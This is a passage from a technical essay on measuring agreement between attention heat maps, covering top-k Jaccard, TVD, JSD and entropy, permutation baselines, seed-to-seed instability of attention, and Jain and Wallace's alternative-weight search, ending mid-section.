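The attention of Models A and B lies between the sparse and dense extremes. Closer to either extreme, the distance between two heat maps can be small when measured on the top tokens but large when measured on the full weights, or the reverse. Three made-up pairs of models show how this happens: one with sparse attention on a long text, one with dense attention on a short text, and one in which one model's distribution is a cut-down copy of the other's.

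### Sparse attention on a long text

Suppose two models read a text of 1,858 tokens, the average length of the hospital records in Madhyastha and Jain's diabetes dataset. Both models put a weight of 0.198 on each of the same five tokens, for a total of 0.99. The other 1,853 tokens share the remaining 0.01, with random weights that are unrelated between the two models.

The heat maps would look identical, with five dark words and everything else white. TVD can't exceed 0.01, because the models differ only in how they divide the last 0.01 of the attention. TVD would be about 0.005 if the noise came from an exponential distribution, which produces many small positive numbers and a few large ones.

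The top 20% of this text is 372 tokens. Both models give meaningful attention to only five tokens, the same five in each, and noise determines the other 367 in each top set. Two random choices of 367 tokens from the remaining 1,853 have about 73 in common, so the top sets share about 78 of the 666 tokens in their union. Their Jaccard distance is 0.88, almost the same as the average of 0.89 expected for models with completely unrelated attention. At k = 5, the distance would be 0.

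Madhyastha and Jain looked only at the top tokens to avoid weights close to zero, but a fixed percentage of the tokens in a long text can still include those weights. Kendall's tau, which is about 0.005 here, has the same problem because both tokens belong to the noise in more than 99% of the token pairs.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, limit this noise by capping the ranks. They give every token below 10,000th place the rank 10,001 and then compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Their texts had about 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, so the top 30% or 15% kept their original ranks. For the made-up pair, a cap at the top 20% gives a correlation of only about 0.04, while a cap at the fifth token gives 1. The cap therefore has to match the number of tokens that hold the attention weight.

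Real attention can be concentrated enough for this to matter. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about texts that averaged 2,300 tokens. In almost every layer and head, the top 256 tokens held 95% of the weight. The top 20% of a text that long is 460 tokens, so 204 of them would come from the tokens that share the remaining 5% of the weight. If two models agreed exactly on the weights of the top 256 tokens and ranked the rest at random, their TVD would be at most 0.05, but their Jaccard distance would be about 0.57.

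The tail also seems to matter little for the model's answers. When Deshmukh and colleagues restricted attention to the top 2.5% of tokens in every layer except the first, the model answered questions about as accurately as with full attention.

They also use a measure that avoids the problem. To compare two layers, they take one layer's top-k tokens, add up the other layer's weight on them, and divide by that other layer's weight on its own top-k tokens. The same ratio can compare two models. It is 0.997 for the made-up pair at the top 20%, because swapping one noise token for another barely changes the total weight. A shared attention sink also raises this ratio, so a value near 1 doesn't show that two models agree on the rest of the text.

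### Dense attention on a short text

Suppose two models process a text of ten tokens. Each puts 0.107 on three tokens and 0.097 on the other seven, but the two sets of three have no token in common. The top-3 Jaccard distance is 1, the largest possible. Yet the weights differ by only 0.01 on six tokens and are equal on the other four, so TVD is 0.03 and JSD is 0.0007.

Few readers could see the difference between 0.107 and 0.097 in the shading. Jaccard distance and rank measures treat a small difference in attention like a large one. The two models rank nine pairs of tokens in opposite orders and no pair in the same order, so Kendall's tau-b is −0.43.

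A single transformer can contain both sparse and dense attention. Deshmukh and colleagues found that attention in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was considerably flatter than in the others. A Jaccard distance averaged over all layers could therefore mix large values caused by noise in the tails of sparse layers with large values caused by near-ties in a dense one.

### A distribution and its truncated copy

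Systems designed to save computation often keep only the tokens with the largest weights and rescale those weights to sum to 1. Suppose one model spreads its weight almost evenly over ten tokens, with differences just large enough to rank them. A second model has the same scores but drops the two lowest tokens, which hold 0.2 of the weight. Each of the eight remaining weights rises from about 0.1 to about 0.125.

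Let α be the share of the attention weight that the truncation drops. The top-k sets are identical for any k up to the number of kept tokens, so their Jaccard distance is 0. TVD equals α, because the dropped tokens lose α in total and the kept tokens gain it. KL divergence is again infinite from the full distribution to the truncated one. In the other direction it is −ln(1 − α), which is 0.223 for α = 0.2.

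Fan and Tan show that JSD also depends only on α:

JSD = ln 2 + ½(1 − α) ln(1 − α) − ½(2 − α) ln(2 − α)

The proof uses the fact that rescaling preserves proportions. If q is a kept token's weight after truncation, its weight in the full distribution is (1 − α)q, and the average of the two is q(2 − α)/2. The ratios inside the logarithms are therefore the same for every kept token: 2(1 − α)/(2 − α) for the full distribution and 2/(2 − α) for the truncated one. For a dropped token, the average is half the full weight, so the ratio is 2. Adding the terms gives the formula.

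| Share dropped (α), equal to TVD | JSD | KL divergence, truncated to full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.223 |
| 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | 2.303 |

Fan and Tan checked the formula on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They kept only the top tokens in each of about 270,000 attention distributions, which originally covered up to 256 tokens each, and α ranged from 0 to 0.943. The measured JSD never differed from the formula by more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about the precision of the stored weights. Since the formula is an identity, the check mainly confirms that rounding introduces little error.

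How much attention weight a truncation drops depends on which tokens it keeps. Fan and Tan found that keeping the top 32 of 1,024 tokens dropped 20% of GPT-2's attention weight on average, while keeping a window of 32 neighbouring tokens dropped 63% and keeping 32 random tokens dropped 97%.

The average JSD for the top 32 tokens was 0.086, although the formula gives about 0.076 for the average α of 0.202. JSD rises faster as α grows, so distributions with above-average α raise the mean JSD by more than the others lower it. Solving the formula for α with a JSD of 0.086 therefore gives about 0.23, which is higher than the actual average of 0.202.

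The formula is also limited to comparing distributions computed from the same scores. If a model runs with truncated attention, each layer passes on a slightly different output, so later layers compute different scores and the weights they keep no longer have the same proportions as under full attention.

### The three pairs compared

In this table, the noise on the long text is exponential. The captured weight is Deshmukh and colleagues' ratio for the same top set that the Jaccard distance uses.

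| Measure | Sparse, 1,858 tokens | Dense, ten tokens | Dense and its truncation (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance | 0.88 (top 20%), 0 (top 5) | 1 (top 3) | 0 (up to top 8) |
| Captured weight | 0.997 (top 20%), 1 (top 5) | 0.91 (top 3) | 1 (up to top 8) |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.005 | −0.43 | 0.99 |
| TVD | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Weighted Jaccard distance | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.333 |
| JSD | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.075 |
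| KL divergence | 0.010 both ways | 0.003 both ways | infinite one way, 0.223 the other |
| Effective number of tokens | 5.6 and 5.6 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 10 and 8 |

Jaccard distance and TVD differ most on the truncated pair, which is the closest by Jaccard distance (tied with the long text if the top 5 tokens are compared there) and the farthest apart by TVD. TVD seems more sensible for the other two pairs, because it is small where the heat maps look alike, but it is small for different reasons. On the long text, the models agree on five tokens out of 1,858, which would be almost impossible by chance. On the short text, any two models with such flat attention would have a small TVD, whichever tokens they favoured.

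### The chance level depends on sparsity

The chance level of top-k Jaccard distance depends only on k and the length of the text. For distances on the full weights, it also depends on how concentrated the weights are.

Suppose each model spreads its weight evenly over its own random set of s of the n tokens in a text. The two sets share s²/n tokens on average. Each shared token has a weight of 1/s in both models, so the models have s/n of their weight in common on average, and their expected TVD is 1 − s/n. The expected TVD is 0 when both models spread their weight over all the tokens, and rises to 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 for a long text, when each puts all its weight on one random token.

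Real weights are rarely equal. A simple way to simulate uneven ones is to draw an exponential random number for every token and divide by the total. This makes every possible distribution equally likely, a choice known as the flat Dirichlet distribution. *Expected value and a Cayley-Menger type formula* (2024) uses it to study the average transport distance between random distributions. The average TVD takes only a few steps:

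1. The probability that one token's weight exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. The probability that its weight exceeds x in both models is the square of this, (1 − x)²ⁿ⁻².
3. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives the average of the smaller weight, 1/(2n − 1).
4. Over n tokens, the models therefore have n/(2n − 1) of their weight in common, so the average TVD is (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

This is 0.47 for ten tokens and almost exactly 0.50 for 1,858. JSD on a long text averages ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. The table compares these values with other unrelated pairs on long texts:

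| How each model distributes its weight | Effective number, as a share of all tokens | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all tokens | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential draws | 66% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Evenly over a random half | 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Evenly over a random tenth | 10% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| All on one random token | near 0% | near 1 | near 0.69 |

No single threshold for a "small" distance can therefore suit every layer or dataset. A TVD of 0.5 would be no better than chance for exponential weights, but strong evidence of agreement if each model attended to a tenth of the text. A JSD of 0.25 would be worse than chance for exponential weights but better than chance for weights spread evenly over half the tokens, although the chance TVD is 0.5 in both cases.

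One chance level per head isn't enough either, because a head's concentration can change with the input. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) sorts the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by attention entropy and reports that the sorting changes with the context. Concentration can also depend on training. According to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention at every text length tested, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Two models trained on long sequences would have a higher chance level than two trained on short ones, so the raw distances for the two pairs aren't directly comparable.

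### A permutation test for each input

A permutation test keeps Model A's attention weights in place, shuffles Model B's among the tokens, and recomputes the distance. The average distance over many shuffles is the chance level for that input. The test calculates the p-value as Gröger and colleagues' test does, by counting the shuffles that give a distance no larger than the observed one.

Shuffling leaves both models' entropies unchanged, so it separates agreement about tokens from similarity in concentration.

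For TVD, the average over all shuffles has an exact formula:

chance TVD = (1/2n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − qⱼ|

After a random shuffle, each of Model B's weights is equally likely to land on any token, so the formula averages the difference over every possible pairing of a Model A weight with a Model B weight. If both models have the same set of weights in different orders, the chance level equals the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and so it measures how unequal the weights are.

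Sorting both models' weights and comparing largest with largest, second largest with second largest, and so on gives the smallest TVD that any shuffle could reach. This minimum is also useful because it reflects only differences in the sizes of the weights.

| Pair | Smallest possible TVD | Observed TVD | Average TVD after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 1,858 tokens | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
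| Dense, ten tokens | 0 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Dense and its truncation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Models A and B, shuffling all ten words | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.605 |
| Models A and B, shuffling content words only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The models agree very strongly on the long text. On the short dense text, the observed TVD is above the average after shuffling and is the highest value any shuffle could produce. TVD and Jaccard distance no longer conflict here, because the models prefer different tokens but too weakly for the difference to matter. A test against chance measures only whether two models agree on tokens, so the distance is still needed to show how much attention weight the disagreement involves.

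The test fails for the truncated pair because the full distribution is so flat that TVD is 0.20 whichever two tokens the other model drops. TVD therefore can't show that the truncation kept the top tokens in order, but Jaccard distance and Kendall's tau can.

Models A and B are closer than they are after an average shuffle, but about 11% of shuffles bring them at least as close. Most of those shuffles put the two models' largest weights on the same word, which happens in one shuffle out of ten. A single ten-word sentence is therefore weak evidence that the models agree, even when the TVD is well below the chance level.

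The comparison also depends on which words one shuffles. If only the five content words are shuffled, 40% of shuffles bring the models at least as close as they were before, and the chance level falls to 0.41. As with Kendall's tau, most of the apparent agreement came from the function words. An attention sink should also stay in place, because moving it raises the chance level and makes two models look more alike than they are. Pairing the models' weights on different texts of the same length gives a stricter baseline, because it preserves any shared preference for particular positions.

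Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, used a shuffled control to study a model that answers questions about images. They gave the model the correct answer and recorded its attention over the image patches as a reference. Then they measured the JSD between this reference and the attention behind each token of the model's own answers. Across 1,429 answers to 200 questions, wrong answers were farther from the reference than correct ones on average.

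That gap could have come from a difference in concentration alone. If attention were sparser during wrong answers, for example, its JSD from almost any reference might be larger. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the reference weights among the image patches, which kept their values and entropy the same. The gap nearly vanished, so it depended on where in the image the model attended. They compared attention within one model, but the same control works for comparing two models.

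They also point out that similarity to the reference varies with the question, the number of patches and how concentrated the reference is. Their training method subtracts each answer's average similarity and uses only the differences between its tokens. A comparison of several models could similarly rank pairs of models within each input before averaging across inputs.

### Which measure to use, and why entropy belongs beside it

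For sparse attention on a long text, TVD or JSD is better than Jaccard distance on a fixed percentage of tokens. If the display highlights words and a set measure is necessary, the number of tokens in each set, k, should depend on the weights. For example, the smallest set that holds 95% of the weight has five tokens in each of the made-up sparse models, and the Jaccard distance between those sets is 0. Using the top 20% of tokens is safer on short texts, where that is only a few tokens.

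When attention is dense, top-k sets and ranks mostly reflect tiny differences between weights, so comparing TVD with its shuffled chance level is more informative. A small TVD alone doesn't make the heat map a stable explanation. If the chance level is also small, neither model singles out any word, so the heat map explains little.

When one model's attention is sparser than the other's, comparing them requires a measure that stays finite when some weights are zero, which rules out KL divergence. TVD or JSD works, along with a top-k measure to check whether both models give the most weight to the same words.

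Reporting each model's entropy helps in all three situations because it shows roughly which kind of attention the distance describes and whether the models concentrate their weight to the same degree. For example, truncation gives a TVD of 0.2 and a JSD of 0.075 whether it drops two tokens with weights of 0.1 each or 1,000 tokens with weights of 0.0002 each. If eight equally weighted tokens remain, the effective number of tokens falls from 10 to 8 in the first case and from 35 to 8 in the second.

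Entropy can't replace a distance, since Models A and B have nearly equal entropies but a TVD of 0.40. Tokui and colleagues compared language models before and after further training on long texts, using entropy to measure how concentrated attention was and their capped rank correlation to measure how much the order of the tokens had changed. Entropy fell for every model design they tested, so attention became more concentrated. Neither measure fully explained why some designs were better at finding information in long texts, and Tokui and colleagues note that low entropy doesn't show that the attended tokens are relevant.

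Raw entropies are hard to compare across texts of different lengths. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, divides each entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of items the model can attend to. The result runs from 0 to 1. Its two datasets have 4 and 35 such items, so their maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6.

Entropy must also be computed on each input before averaging. If a head puts all its weight on the first token in one text and all of it on the second token in another, its entropy is 0 both times. Averaging the weights first would split them evenly between the two tokens and give an entropy of 0.69, as if the head attended to two tokens in each text instead of one.

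## What retraining with another random seed does to attention

A retrained pair is two models that differ only in their random seed, so comparing their attention shows whether a heat map would look similar after retraining. The seed affects more of the model in some experiments than in others. Bali and colleagues trained language models from scratch, while Madhyastha and Jain started all their classifiers from the same pretrained word vectors. Zafar, Donini and colleagues reused an entire pretrained encoder and randomised only the layers above it. Agreement between two models' explanations is less surprising when the models share more before training.

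### Classifiers with one attention distribution per text

Madhyastha and Jain trained bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks (CNNs, which read a text through short sliding windows) on seven datasets, with average text lengths from 14 to 2,188 tokens. They trained each classifier with ten seeds and compared attention across the resulting 45 pairs, using KL divergence, which they call entropy, and Jaccard distance on the top 20% of tokens. In an appendix, they repeated the KL comparison with 100 seeds on three of the datasets and saw similar patterns.

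KL divergence was lowest on film-review sentences and highest on the hospital records in the diabetes dataset, and the LSTMs were somewhat less stable than the CNNs. But KL divergence depends on text length. Suppose one model puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly, while another does the same with a different token. The TVD is about 0.90 whether the text has 19 tokens or 1,858, the average lengths in these two datasets, but the KL divergence rises from 4.55 to 8.75. The Jaccard distance is also a problem on the hospital records, because tokens with almost no weight may fill most of the top 20%. Neither measure alone shows that attention is less stable on hospital records than on film reviews.

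The 40–60% of important units that Madhyastha and Jain found to differ between seeds could be a Jaccard distance or a share of each list, and the two readings lead to different verdicts:

| Reading of "40–60% differ" | Share of each top-20% list that differs | Jaccard distance | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance | 25–43% | 0.40–0.60 | 0.46–0.69 |
| Share of each list | 40–60% | 0.57–0.75 | 0.25–0.50 |
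| Unrelated models, for comparison | 80% | 0.89 | 0 |

On either reading, retrained models agree on their top tokens much more than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues borrowed a scale on which stability below 0.40 is poor and above 0.75 is excellent. On that scale, stability is intermediate throughout under the first reading and sometimes poor under the second. At least a quarter of the highlighted words would probably change after retraining, so a user who saw only one heat map would still have reason to worry.

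Madhyastha and Jain included every test text, not only those for which the models predicted the same label, so some of the disagreement may come from texts for which the predictions also differ.

### Training for more stable attention

Madhyastha and Jain also proposed a way to make training less sensitive to the seed. Their method keeps a running average of the model's parameters, updates it after every batch, and replaces the parameters with the average at the end of each pass through the data. A variant updates the average only after larger-than-usual changes to the parameters.

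In the one case for which the paper gives a figure, both versions cut the average KL divergence between CNNs by about 60%. The 72% in the abstract is the average reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, and more stable accuracy would not show that attention had become more stable. On the diabetes records, the standard deviation of accuracy fell by 89%, from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but the CNN's mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%.

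A 60% cut in KL divergence also means that the differences in attention weights shrink by only about 37%, because KL divergence between similar distributions grows with the square of their differences. Some of the improvement could come from flatter attention rather than from the models giving high weight to the same words. The running average includes parameters from the earliest batches, which are still close to their starting values, and this could keep attention scores small and the attention flat. Reporting the entropy of each model's attention would help show whether this happened.

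Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, built stability into the definition of a replacement for ordinary attention. The replacement must satisfy three conditions on every input:

- Its prediction is within a small distance γ of the prediction with ordinary attention.
- Its top-k set has an overlap rate of at least β with the top-k set of ordinary attention.
- Adding any change of size R or less to its weights changes the prediction by at most α.

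To test stability across seeds, they trained recurrent networks with different seeds, chose one as the base model and computed the JSD between its attention and that of each of the others. They plotted the largest JSD for each text. These values were generally closer to zero and less widely spread with the replacement than with ordinary attention. The extremely small JSDs elsewhere in their results, some below one millionth, measure the effect of changing words or word vectors in the input, not the seed.

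The overlap condition limits how much the replacement can improve stability across seeds. Suppose two retrained models share half of their top-k tokens under ordinary attention, and each replacement must share at least 90% of its top-k tokens with its own model's ordinary attention. By the triangle inequality, the two replacements still differ on at least 50 − 10 − 10 = 30% of their top-k tokens.

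The third condition also makes predictions depend less on the attention weights. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an infinite R and an α of zero, but then no change to the weights could affect the prediction, so the weights couldn't explain it. In practice they aim for a large R and a small α, which leaves the weights some influence.

### Attention heads in language models

Bali and colleagues studied 26 configurations of GPT-style language models with 2 to 12 layers. They trained each configuration with 50 seeds, or five for the two 12-layer configurations. For each of 100 prompts, they turned a head's full attention matrix, with one row of weights per position, into a list of numbers and computed its cosine similarity to the lists from other heads. A head's stability score is its similarity to the most similar head in the same layer of a retrained model, averaged over prompts and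 models.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with model depth. When Bali and colleagues searched for each head's best match across all layers, the scores rose slightly, as expected from a larger search, but most best matches were still at a similar depth.

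The researchers also cut 20 prompts to lengths from 5 to 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. However, all heads necessarily agree in the first row of the attention matrix, which could raise the cosine similarity on short prompts. The table shows a test of this effect on pairs of unrelated heads. Its values for exponential weights are approximate.

| How each head distributes its weight | 5 tokens | 5 tokens, without first row | 50 tokens | 50 tokens, without first row |
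|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one random token in each row | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Exponential random weights | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 on the first token, exponential weights on the rest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The objection is partly right. Without a shared sink, unrelated heads look much more alike on 5 tokens than on 50, and the first row accounts for some of this. But even without that row, the similarity still falls as prompts get longer, because the next few rows also cover very few tokens. Some of the decline that Bali and colleagues observed may therefore reflect the matrix's shape rather than greater disagreement on longer texts. A shuffled baseline for each prompt length would show how much of it does.

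The first row matters much less for the score of 0.70. If that row makes up a share f of each list's squared length, removing it changes a cosine similarity c to (c − f)/(1 − f). On a 50-token prompt, this lowers 0.70 to about 0.69 for heads that put all their weight on one token in each row, and to about 0.65 for heads with exponential weights.

The table also shows a larger problem with comparing layers. Every layer has the same first row, but the cosine similarity expected by chance depends on how each head distributes its weight. A score of 0.70 would be little better than chance for exponential weights on a 50-token prompt, but strong evidence of agreement for very sparse attention without a sink. The first layer's score of 1.0 could mean that retraining reproduces detailed patterns, or only that the layer's heads are flat or have a strong sink. Bali and colleagues also found that heads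 resemble each other more within the early and late layers than within the middle layers, which makes a good match easier to find in the early and late layers.

The same uncertainty affects Bali and colleagues' most practical result. Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with little change in how well the models predicted text. They suggest that AdamW helps by limiting parameter growth. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer models. But larger query weights can also produce larger attention scores and sparser attention, which lowers the cosine similarity between unrelated heads. Weight decay may also strengthen sinks, as Gu and colleagues found in their small models, and a shared sink raises cosine similarity. AdamW may well make heads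 attend to more similar content across seeds, but the stability scores alone can't distinguish this from changes in how concentrated attention is.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured how much weight each attention head puts on the immediately preceding token, rather than comparing whole attention matrices. The measurement left out the first position and covered four sizes of the language model Pythia, with nine seeds per size. Heads that attend strongly to the preceding token emerged at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest such head in each model explained 95% of the variance across seeds, sizes and training steps. The location of these heads in the network was much less consistent. Two retrained models can therefore develop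 the same kind of head in different places, so comparing only matching layers would miss some of that agreement.

### Why retrained models disagree

Zafar, Donini and colleagues suggest that the instability they found in gradients and SHAP scores may come partly from retrained models relying on different words that support the same prediction. In their example, two models correctly classify a positive film review containing the phrase "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Each model's top 25% of tokens contains six tokens, but the two sets share only "at" and "yarn", for a Jaccard distance of 0.80. Two shared tokens is about what one would expect by chance.

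In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested what happens when only one word matters. They fine-tuned 200 transformer classifiers per dataset with different seeds and compared models with similar accuracy on texts where all of them gave the same prediction. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each token a share of the credit. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models.

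In one dataset, the classes differed only in whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James". All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were almost perfectly stable, with high relevance only for the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability fell to about 0.7 for that class. The models still predicted correctly, but those sentences no longer contained a word that LRP could highlight as the reason.

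Individual models agree less with each other than with the average explanation, because averaging about 100 explanations removes most of the noise in any single one. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, each model's correlation with the average is close to √r, so a correlation of 0.7 with the average means a correlation of only about 0.5 between two individual models.

On real text, explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics than for French press articles that the models sorted into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the scientific fields, but note that the datasets also differ in language and text length. If they are right, retraining changes explanations least when the text contains a few words that any accurate model would have to use. Their experiments used LRP, so they provide only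 indirect evidence about attention.

Randomness in the explanation method can also make explanations differ. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates this from the effect of retraining, using five bidirectional LSTMs per course that perform equally well. Changing the model's seed caused large variations in the importance of each feature, while changing the explanation method's seed had a much smaller effect, and almost none for two of the courses. Attention weights need no separate explanation method with its own seed, so apart from small numerical errors, a difference in attention across a retrained pair must come from a difference between the models.

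### From different attention to unreliable attention

It is tempting to conclude from a large distance across a retrained pair that attention is an unreliable explanation. If "unreliable" means unfaithful, the argument needs four premises:

1. The two models make the same prediction for the text.
2. Their attention differs in a way that matters to the explanation.
3. Models trained in the same way that make the same prediction also use the same reasoning process.
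4. A faithful explanation gives the same result whenever the reasoning process is the same.

It follows that attention is unfaithful to at least one of the models.

Checking whether the predictions match is easy. Zafar, Donini and colleagues kept only texts on which their models agreed, 88–98% of the test set. Showing that the difference in attention matters takes more care, since the difference could come from the choice of k, noise in small weights, mismatched heads or weights that don't affect the output. The fourth premise is close to a definition of faithfulness, at least if both explanations describe the process at the same level of detail.

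Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the models use the same reasoning, a version of what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption. Madhyastha and Jain assume something close to this when they claim that the factors behind a decision should be approximately consistent whatever the seed. That consistency is reasonable to want, but there is little reason to think that training guarantees it. Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability with gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. If the explanations from several methods change after retraining, the models probably rely on different words, although all the methods could be unreliable.

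*More Than Words*, by Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, instead treats a low overlap between retrained models' explanations as a sign that the explanation method isn't robust, citing earlier tests by Zafar, Donini and colleagues. But a faithful method would also produce a low overlap if the models had learned to use different words.

In the running example, both heat maps could be faithful. Suppose Model A relies mainly on "brilliant" and Model B on "moving". Either word is enough to make the review positive, so the models make the same prediction for different reasons. A method that gave the models the same heat map would be wrong about at least one.

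Deleting words could help distinguish this case from unfaithful attention. One would delete the top words in Model A's heat map from the text and measure the change in each model's output, then repeat this with Model B's top words. If both maps are faithful, each model's output should change more when its own top words are missing than when the other model's are. If it makes no difference whose words one deletes, the maps don't reflect what distinguishes the two models. Deletion can produce unnatural text, so this evidence wouldn't be conclusive.

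A weaker conclusion holds whether or not the models use the same reasoning. If attention differs substantially between retrained models, one model's heat map can't show which words other models trained in the same way would rely on. This undermines general claims about which words make reviews positive, but not the use of a heat map to debug the model it came from.

### Stable attention can be unfaithful

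A small distance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, either. If every retrained model spread its attention evenly over the text, the TVD between any two would be 0. Their heat maps would be identical but wouldn't single out any word, even if all the models based their predictions on "brilliant".

Averaging heat maps from many retrained models has a similar drawback. The average changes less between sets of seeds, but it may not describe any of the models. Averaging Models A and B gives "brilliant" and "moving" equal weights of 0.325, although each model gives one of the words more than twice as much weight as the other. The average is useful for summarising a group of models, but not for explaining one model's prediction.

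Zafar, Donini and colleagues' results show that stability and faithfulness can diverge in practice. They tested faithfulness by removing tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed, so a better explanation needs fewer removals. The table sets the results beside the Jaccard distances on the top 25% of tokens, including those from the classifiers with reset final layers, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and dataset:

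| Explanation method | Tokens removed before the prediction changes | Distance between retrained models | Distance between trained and reset models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 48% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 47% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients summed along a path from a blank input) | 44% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 27% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
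| Random scores | 62% | about 0.86 (chance) | about 0.86 (chance) |

Gradients were slightly more stable than SHAP, but SHAP did much better on the removal test. SHAP was also the only method whose explanations changed greatly when the final layers' training was undone. Attention is not one of these methods, but like gradients, it could owe much of its stability to a shared encoder.

Shared preferences for certain words or positions can also make explanations stable. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares the most important token across ten seeds with the results of random models, and reports recurring patterns that chance alone doesn't explain. An explanation method that always favoured the first word would look stable in such a comparison, regardless of which words the model had used.

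Hu and colleagues argue that making attention more stable makes it more faithful, and their replacement for ordinary attention did well on both. In BERT on film-review sentences, removing the top-ranked tokens had a much larger effect with the replacement than with ordinary attention (0.497 against 0.003). But another method in the same comparison, based on adversarial training, made attention more stable and less faithful on these tests. After the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, the JSD between the old and new attention was 0.006 with the adversarial method and 0.315 with ordinary attention. Removing the top tokens had an even smaller effect with the adversarial method than with ordinary attention (0.000045 against 0.003), and the top tokens alone reproduced the prediction less well. The replacement's better results may therefore come from other parts of its training, such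 as the requirement to keep the same top tokens as ordinary attention.

Choosing the most stable heads could also leave out the parts of a model that matter most. When Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time, unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

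## Different attention with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace kept one trained classifier and replaced only its attention weights. This makes it easier to tell how much the weights matter to the prediction than comparing two retrained models, which differ in all their parameters. For many texts, very different weights gave almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace took this, along with the weak correlation between attention and other importance scores, as evidence that attention is not a faithful explanation.

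### The adversarial search

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. On many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally had a large weight. In the hostile film review where "waste" stood out, the median change was 0.006.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. For each text, the search works as follows:

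1. Run the classifier and keep its hidden states, its attention weights and its prediction.
2. Look for several alternative sets of weights that have the largest possible JSD from the original weights, with a smaller reward for differing from one another.
3. Penalise any set that changes the prediction by a TVD of more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers.
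4. Report the largest JSD among the sets that stay within this limit.

For many texts, the JSD was near its maximum of 0.69. In the hostile review, the alternative weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Different weights tended to be harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on a few words, as Jain and Wallace had hoped, but this tendency was weak.

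Hospital records that the classifier labelled as diabetic were an exception. The search found only low JSDs for these records, probably because a few tokens are strong evidence of diabetes and the prediction changes substantially without attention to them.

### Why the search succeeds so often

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the classifier's last step in a way that shows how much freedom the search has. The output layer is linear, so the final score z, before its conversion to a probability, is a weighted average:

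z = Σₜ αₜzₜ

Here zₜ is the score the output layer would give if all the attention were on token t. With two classes, alternative weights have to satisfy only two equations, one that makes them sum to 1 and one that keeps z the same. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the weights can change in 177 independent directions, as long as no weight becomes negative.

The search is even easier if most tokens have nearly the same score. A recurrent encoder reads the whole text, so the hidden state at "of" can contain the verdict on the film. In an example from Tutek and Šnajder's standard classifier, most tokens alone gave nearly the same probability as the full text. If the token "of" did the same in the running example, moving all of Model A's attention to it would not change the prediction, and the JSD from the original weights would be 0.64.

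The limit of 0.01 also allows z to change more when the classifier is confident. If the predicted probability is 0.998, z can fall from 6.2 to 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01, and it can rise by any amount. At a probability of 0.5, z can change by only 0.04.

JSD can also be large when the original heat map highlighted nothing. Moving from equal weights on 179 tokens to all the weight on one token gives a JSD of 0.68. The strongest evidence for Jain and Wallace's argument therefore comes from cases where one word originally had a large weight.

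### The exclusivity argument

Jain and Wallace's argument has three premises:

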